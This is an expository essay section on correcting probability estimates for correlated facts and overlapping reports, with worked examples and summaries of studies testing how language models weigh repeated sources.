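A researcher could turn the factory example into a test by showing a model records of 100 projects that match the true table, then asking how likely a certified sustainable project is to make money. A model that uses the joint distribution would answer 43%, and one that assumes independence would answer 30%. The records are necessary because independence is a reasonable guess for a model given only the totals. The researcher should also present the same probabilities as a table in a separate conversation, since the participants in Frankfurt learned more from watching individual returns than from reading a table.

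## Choosing a correction

A company with the product prior needs one missing number, while a company that counts one forecast five times needs a record of where its reports came from. Applying either correction too strongly leads to new mistakes.

### Asking one more question

In Senkov and Kerman's factory example, the naive company knows that 35% of projects are sustainable and 30% are profitable. To repair its table, it needs to ask only what share of the sustainable projects make a profit. The answer is 3 in 7, or about 43%, which fixes the shift:

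c = 0.35 × (0.30 − 0.43) = −0.045

The probability that a project is both sustainable and profitable is therefore 0.105 + 0.045 = 0.15, and the company can fill in the other three cells by subtracting from the totals. For any two yes-or-no facts:

c = probability of the first fact × (probability of the second − probability of the second given the first)

A rough answer can help, because the company multiplies any error in it by 0.35. If someone says 50% instead of 43%, the estimate for "sustainable and profitable" is 2.5 points too high, while the product prior was 4.5 points too low. Any answer between 30% and 56% makes the table more accurate. An answer above 86% can't be right, because it would make more than 30% of all projects profitable.

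The company could ask directly how many projects have both qualities, but people seem to judge that less well. The Princeton students who saw colored shapes overestimated the share of red squares but judged the share of squares among the red shapes quite accurately.

An accountant with no stake in the decision is a better person to ask than the sustainability consultant, who has a reason to overstate the figure.

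Larger tables require more questions. If the company grades sustainability as low, medium or high, it needs the share of profitable projects in two of the three grades and can work out the third from the known total.

### Counting records instead

If nobody knows the answer, the company can estimate it from past projects. Suppose it scores each fact 1 or 0, subtracts the known average from each score, multiplies the two results, and averages these products over its records. The average estimates the covariance, which is 0.045. A single record gives one of four products:

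| Project | Product | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable, profitable | +0.455 | 0.15 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | −0.195 | 0.20 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | −0.245 | 0.15 |
| Unsustainable, loss-making | +0.105 | 0.50 |

These products have a standard deviation of 0.226, five times the covariance, so assuming independence is the better guess until the company has about 25 (5²) records. A company that only counted the projects with both qualities and subtracted 0.105 from their share would need about 63 records, because it would ignore the information in the other cells.

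For weakly correlated facts, the break-even number of records is roughly 1 divided by the square of the correlation. The factory's correlation is 0.21, so its break-even number is about 24 records. A correlation of 0.1 would require about 100, and a correlation of 0.5 about four.

The company can combine its records with the assumption of independence by multiplying the estimated covariance by n ÷ (n + 25), where n is the number of records. This gives the assumption the same weight as 25 records.

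| Records | Typical error, assuming independence | Typical error, records alone | Typical error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| 25 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The best number to use in the blend depends on the covariance the company is trying to find, so the company has to guess from experience how strongly such facts usually go together.

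Twenty-five records is also a threshold for accuracy, not for good decisions. For example, the company with the product prior always makes the mistake of terminating the sustainable project that breaks even at a 40% chance of profit. With 25 records and no blending, it would correctly continue about 59% of the time. If the break-even point were 50%, terminating would be right. The product prior would always lead the company to terminate, but the same 25 records would lead it to continue by mistake about three times in ten. Neglect is safer when it already leads to the right decision, but the company can't tell from its own table whether it does.

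### Four rules for overlapping reports

Correcting for reports that share a source takes more knowledge, and the right rule depends on how much of it the receiver has.

| Rule | What the receiver must know | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the independent items | How each report was produced | Nothing, if that knowledge is right |
| Discount by a known correlation | How strongly the reports' errors are correlated | Little, if the errors fit the formula |
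| Count each source once | Which reports share a source | Anything new in a source's later reports |
| Covariance intersection | How accurate each report is on its own | Much of the benefit of independent reports |

The Bonn experiment required participants to recover the items, and they could work out each hidden number from an average. This is the best rule when it works, but it magnifies errors. When the average covers two numbers, the receiver doubles the reported average and subtracts the known number, so an error of 1 in the reported average becomes an error of 2 in the hidden number.

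Discounting by a known correlation means replacing the number of reports with the effective number.

Covariance intersection is a rule for combining estimates whose error correlations are unknown. The receiver adds the estimates' precisions (1 ÷ variance), as for independent estimates, but first multiplies them by weights that sum to 1. Suppose two surveyors locate a buried pipe. One has an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With weights of one half, the precision in each direction is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625, a variance of 1.6. Treating the surveyors as independent gives the same location but a variance of 0.8, which is right if their errors are unrelated. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the true variance is 1.44, so 0.8 is far too low but 1.6 is still safe.

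The rule is less useful for a single yes-or-no question. The analogous calculation raises each Bayes factor to a power, and the powers sum to 1. The house buyer's estimate therefore stays at 43% after the second report of a leak, which is correct only if the second neighbor copied the first.

To correct for correlation, a receiver has to learn which reports share a source, and the reports themselves may not reveal it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested a program that groups reports by how similar they look. Changing the reports' wording changed the program's average count of sources by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

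### An exact test of counting once

Many systems prompt a language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues built a test that shows the drawbacks of this instruction.

Shao and colleagues invented cases in which a hidden state is either 0 or 1, with a stated prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75% for state 1. Two sources independently form a reading of the state, and each then issues three reports. Each report repeats its source's reading, except that with a fixed probability it gives the opposite. Shao and colleagues kept the accuracy of a single report at 65% and varied only the correlation between two reports from the same source.

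| Correlation between reports from one source | Reading is right | Report flips the reading | Three agreeing reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 reports |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 reports |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 reports |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 report |

When the correlation is 0, the source always knows the state and errors occur only in the reports, so the three reports are independent evidence even though they share a source. When the correlation is 1, the reports are copies of one another.

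The exact posterior follows from Bayes' rule. For each state, the probability of a source's three reports is a sum over its two possible readings, and the probabilities for the two sources multiply. The prompts contained all the information needed for this calculation, including a label showing each report's source.

In one case, the prior is 50% and the correlation is 0.3. One source's reports all say 1. The other's say 1, 0 and 1, in that order. If a source disagrees with itself, a 1 and a 0 cancel exactly, so its three reports are worth one. The exact total is therefore 2.7 reports in favor of state 1. The other rules give different totals:

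| Rule | Net reports in favor of 1 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count all six | 4 | 92% |
| Exact posterior | 2.7 | 84% |
| Discount all six by the known correlation | 2.5 | 82% |
| Count each source's earliest report | 2 | 78% |
| Count each source's majority | 2 | 78% |

If the second source's 0 had arrived first, counting the earliest reports would have left the probability at 50%, even though the evidence would have been the same.

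Shao and colleagues calculated each rule's average squared gap from the exact posterior before they asked a model anything:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Count each distinct wording once | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

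A squared gap of 0.045 means the answer is typically off by about 21 percentage points. Counting only the earliest report is less accurate than counting all the reports when the correlation is at its two lower values, and more accurate at the two higher ones. Counting the majority is much safer, since its only large error is at a correlation of 0.

### Obeying the rule and improving

Shao and colleagues then gave four models 2,976 cases each, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows the average squared gap in each condition.

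| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exact answers, and they followed the instruction in every case. A model that follows the rule ends up with the rule's error, whatever its error was before. At a correlation of 0, their answers went from nearly perfect to typically 21 points off. If they had used those answers to guess the state, they would have guessed right about 7 percentage points less often.

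Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the instruction in most cases. Without it, the model gave agreeing reports too much weight at every correlation level, and this error grew with the correlation while the rule's error shrank. The instruction therefore made the model less accurate at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and more accurate at 0.6 and 1.

GPT-6 Luna mostly did not follow the instruction, but at a correlation of 0 it improved more than any other model. Its answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior, which the model often just repeated. The instruction still moved its answers closer to the exact ones on average, reducing the gap by 0.014. Following the rule perfectly would have reduced it by 0.035. At the other correlations, its gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

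At a correlation of 0, ranking models only by whether they followed the instruction would have put them in exactly the wrong order. To find out whether an instruction helps, a developer has to run the model with and without it on questions with known outcomes and compare the average squared distance between the answers and the outcomes. Because both sets of answers are compared with the same outcomes, the unavoidable uncertainty cancels on average, and the difference estimates the gain without requiring an exact posterior.

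Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting and explained that copies add nothing. It never did noticeable harm but helped little. At a correlation of 1, it reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's squared gap by 0.003, while the instruction to count once reduced it by 0.030.

The near-perfect answers depended on having exact numbers for the dependence. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced those numbers with a verbal description in 998 of the cases. Claude Opus 5.5 then came within a tenth of a percentage point of the full-information answer in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas each had done so in all 998 before. No model could have matched that answer reliably without the numbers, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. But the full-information test does overstate how precisely a model would weigh ordinary documents.

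### Training a model on where reports came from

Instead of instructing a model to use the origin of each report, developers can train it to do so. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They were concerned with conversations in which a person repeats the model's own conclusions back to it and the model treats them as confirmation.

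Each training prompt gave a prior, the track records of several sources, and a set of reports. It also stated whether each report contained a new observation or relayed an earlier one. The researchers wrote these prompts in matched groups. One prompt might contain a single observation, another might add several relays of it, and a third might add a new observation after the relays. Ordinary training rewarded a model for giving the correct probability on individual prompts. The new method also penalized the model if a relay or the order of the reports changed its answer, or if a new observation had the wrong effect after a series of relays.

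| | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, new method | Phi-4-mini, ordinary | Phi-4-mini, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Both measures are in natural log-odds. A drift of 1.01 would move a model's probability from 50% to 73% without new evidence, while a drift of 0.09 would move it only to 52%.

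A model could also eliminate drift by ignoring everything after the first report, so Huang and colleagues tested for this. They compared the models' responses to two reports with the same author and result, one relaying an old observation and the other containing a new one. After ordinary training, the difference between Qwen3-4B's responses was about 3% of the correct size. After the new training, it was 78%. For Phi-4-mini, it rose from 7% to 77%. The models had learned to discount relays without losing their response to new observations.

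In a simulation of three rounds of conversation, users repeated the model's conclusions more often when it sounded confident. The new training cut the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. But the simulated users followed a formula, and real users may not behave that way.

The method assumes that someone supplies a correct record of which report came from which. On priors and track records outside the training range, it made the models respond more accurately to new evidence but worsened their probabilities for individual prompts.

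### Combining reports outside the model

A third option is to have the model read the documents and use a separate formula to combine its findings. The model then doesn't have to follow a rule about sources, but the formula needs a record of the sources and an estimate of how much the reports depend on each other.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read and reported on invented documents. He first combined 1 to 32 reports on a single document as if they were independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32. The problem disappeared as he spread the same number of reports over more documents, up to 16.

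A formula that accounts for all the reports coming from one document must also allow for the model making similar mistakes each time it reads. Bara used separate data to estimate the correlation between these reading errors at 0.72, and a formula that included it gave ranges of about the right width. The formula for the effective number implies that 32 readings with this correlation reduce reading error about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

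*Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), a conference submission that Shao and colleagues describe, uses a formula for AI agents whose retrieved documents partly overlap. It weights each report by 1 ÷ (1 + λ × overlap), where overlap measures how much of the report's material also appears in other reports, and λ sets the strength of the discount. Shao and colleagues adapted the formula to their own cases with λ = 2. Each report fully overlaps with the two others from its source, so it counts as one fifth of a report, and three agreeing reports together count as 0.6. This discount is too strong, because even three exact copies should count as one report. With λ = 1, three copies would count as one report, but so would three independent reports from the same source.

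This shows that a discount designed for one kind of overlap can be wrong for another. It isn't a fair test of the original system, which the submission evaluates by the accuracy of its answers to questions.

### Signs of too much correction

The simplest sign of over-correction is that a second independent report has no effect. Shao and colleagues include a case where the prior is 50%, the correlation is 0, and all six reports are 1. The exact probability is then 98%, but a model that counts each source once gives 78%.

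Another sign is that new evidence counts for less because it arrives after repeated evidence. A tester can check for this by adding the same new observation to two versions of a conversation, one with several relays and one without. The observation should change the odds by the same factor in both.

Over-correcting the prior means seeing too strong a connection between the facts. A company that has heard that sustainability pays might put the chance that a sustainable project is profitable at 70%, when the true figure is 43%. Its estimate for "sustainable and profitable" would be 24.5%, which is 9.5 points too high, about twice the error of the product prior. It would also expect only 8% of unsustainable projects to be profitable, when 23% are, so it can spot the mistake by checking its records of those projects.

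Records can also hide the problem. Suppose that half of the second neighbors copy the first neighbor's report and half inspect the roof, and that a buyer always says 50% when two neighbors report a leak. Exactly half of those roofs leak, so his forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But only 43% of the roofs leak when the second neighbor copied, compared with 69% when she inspected. He is too confident in the first group and too cautious in the second, and he would discover this only by sorting the cases by where the second report came from.
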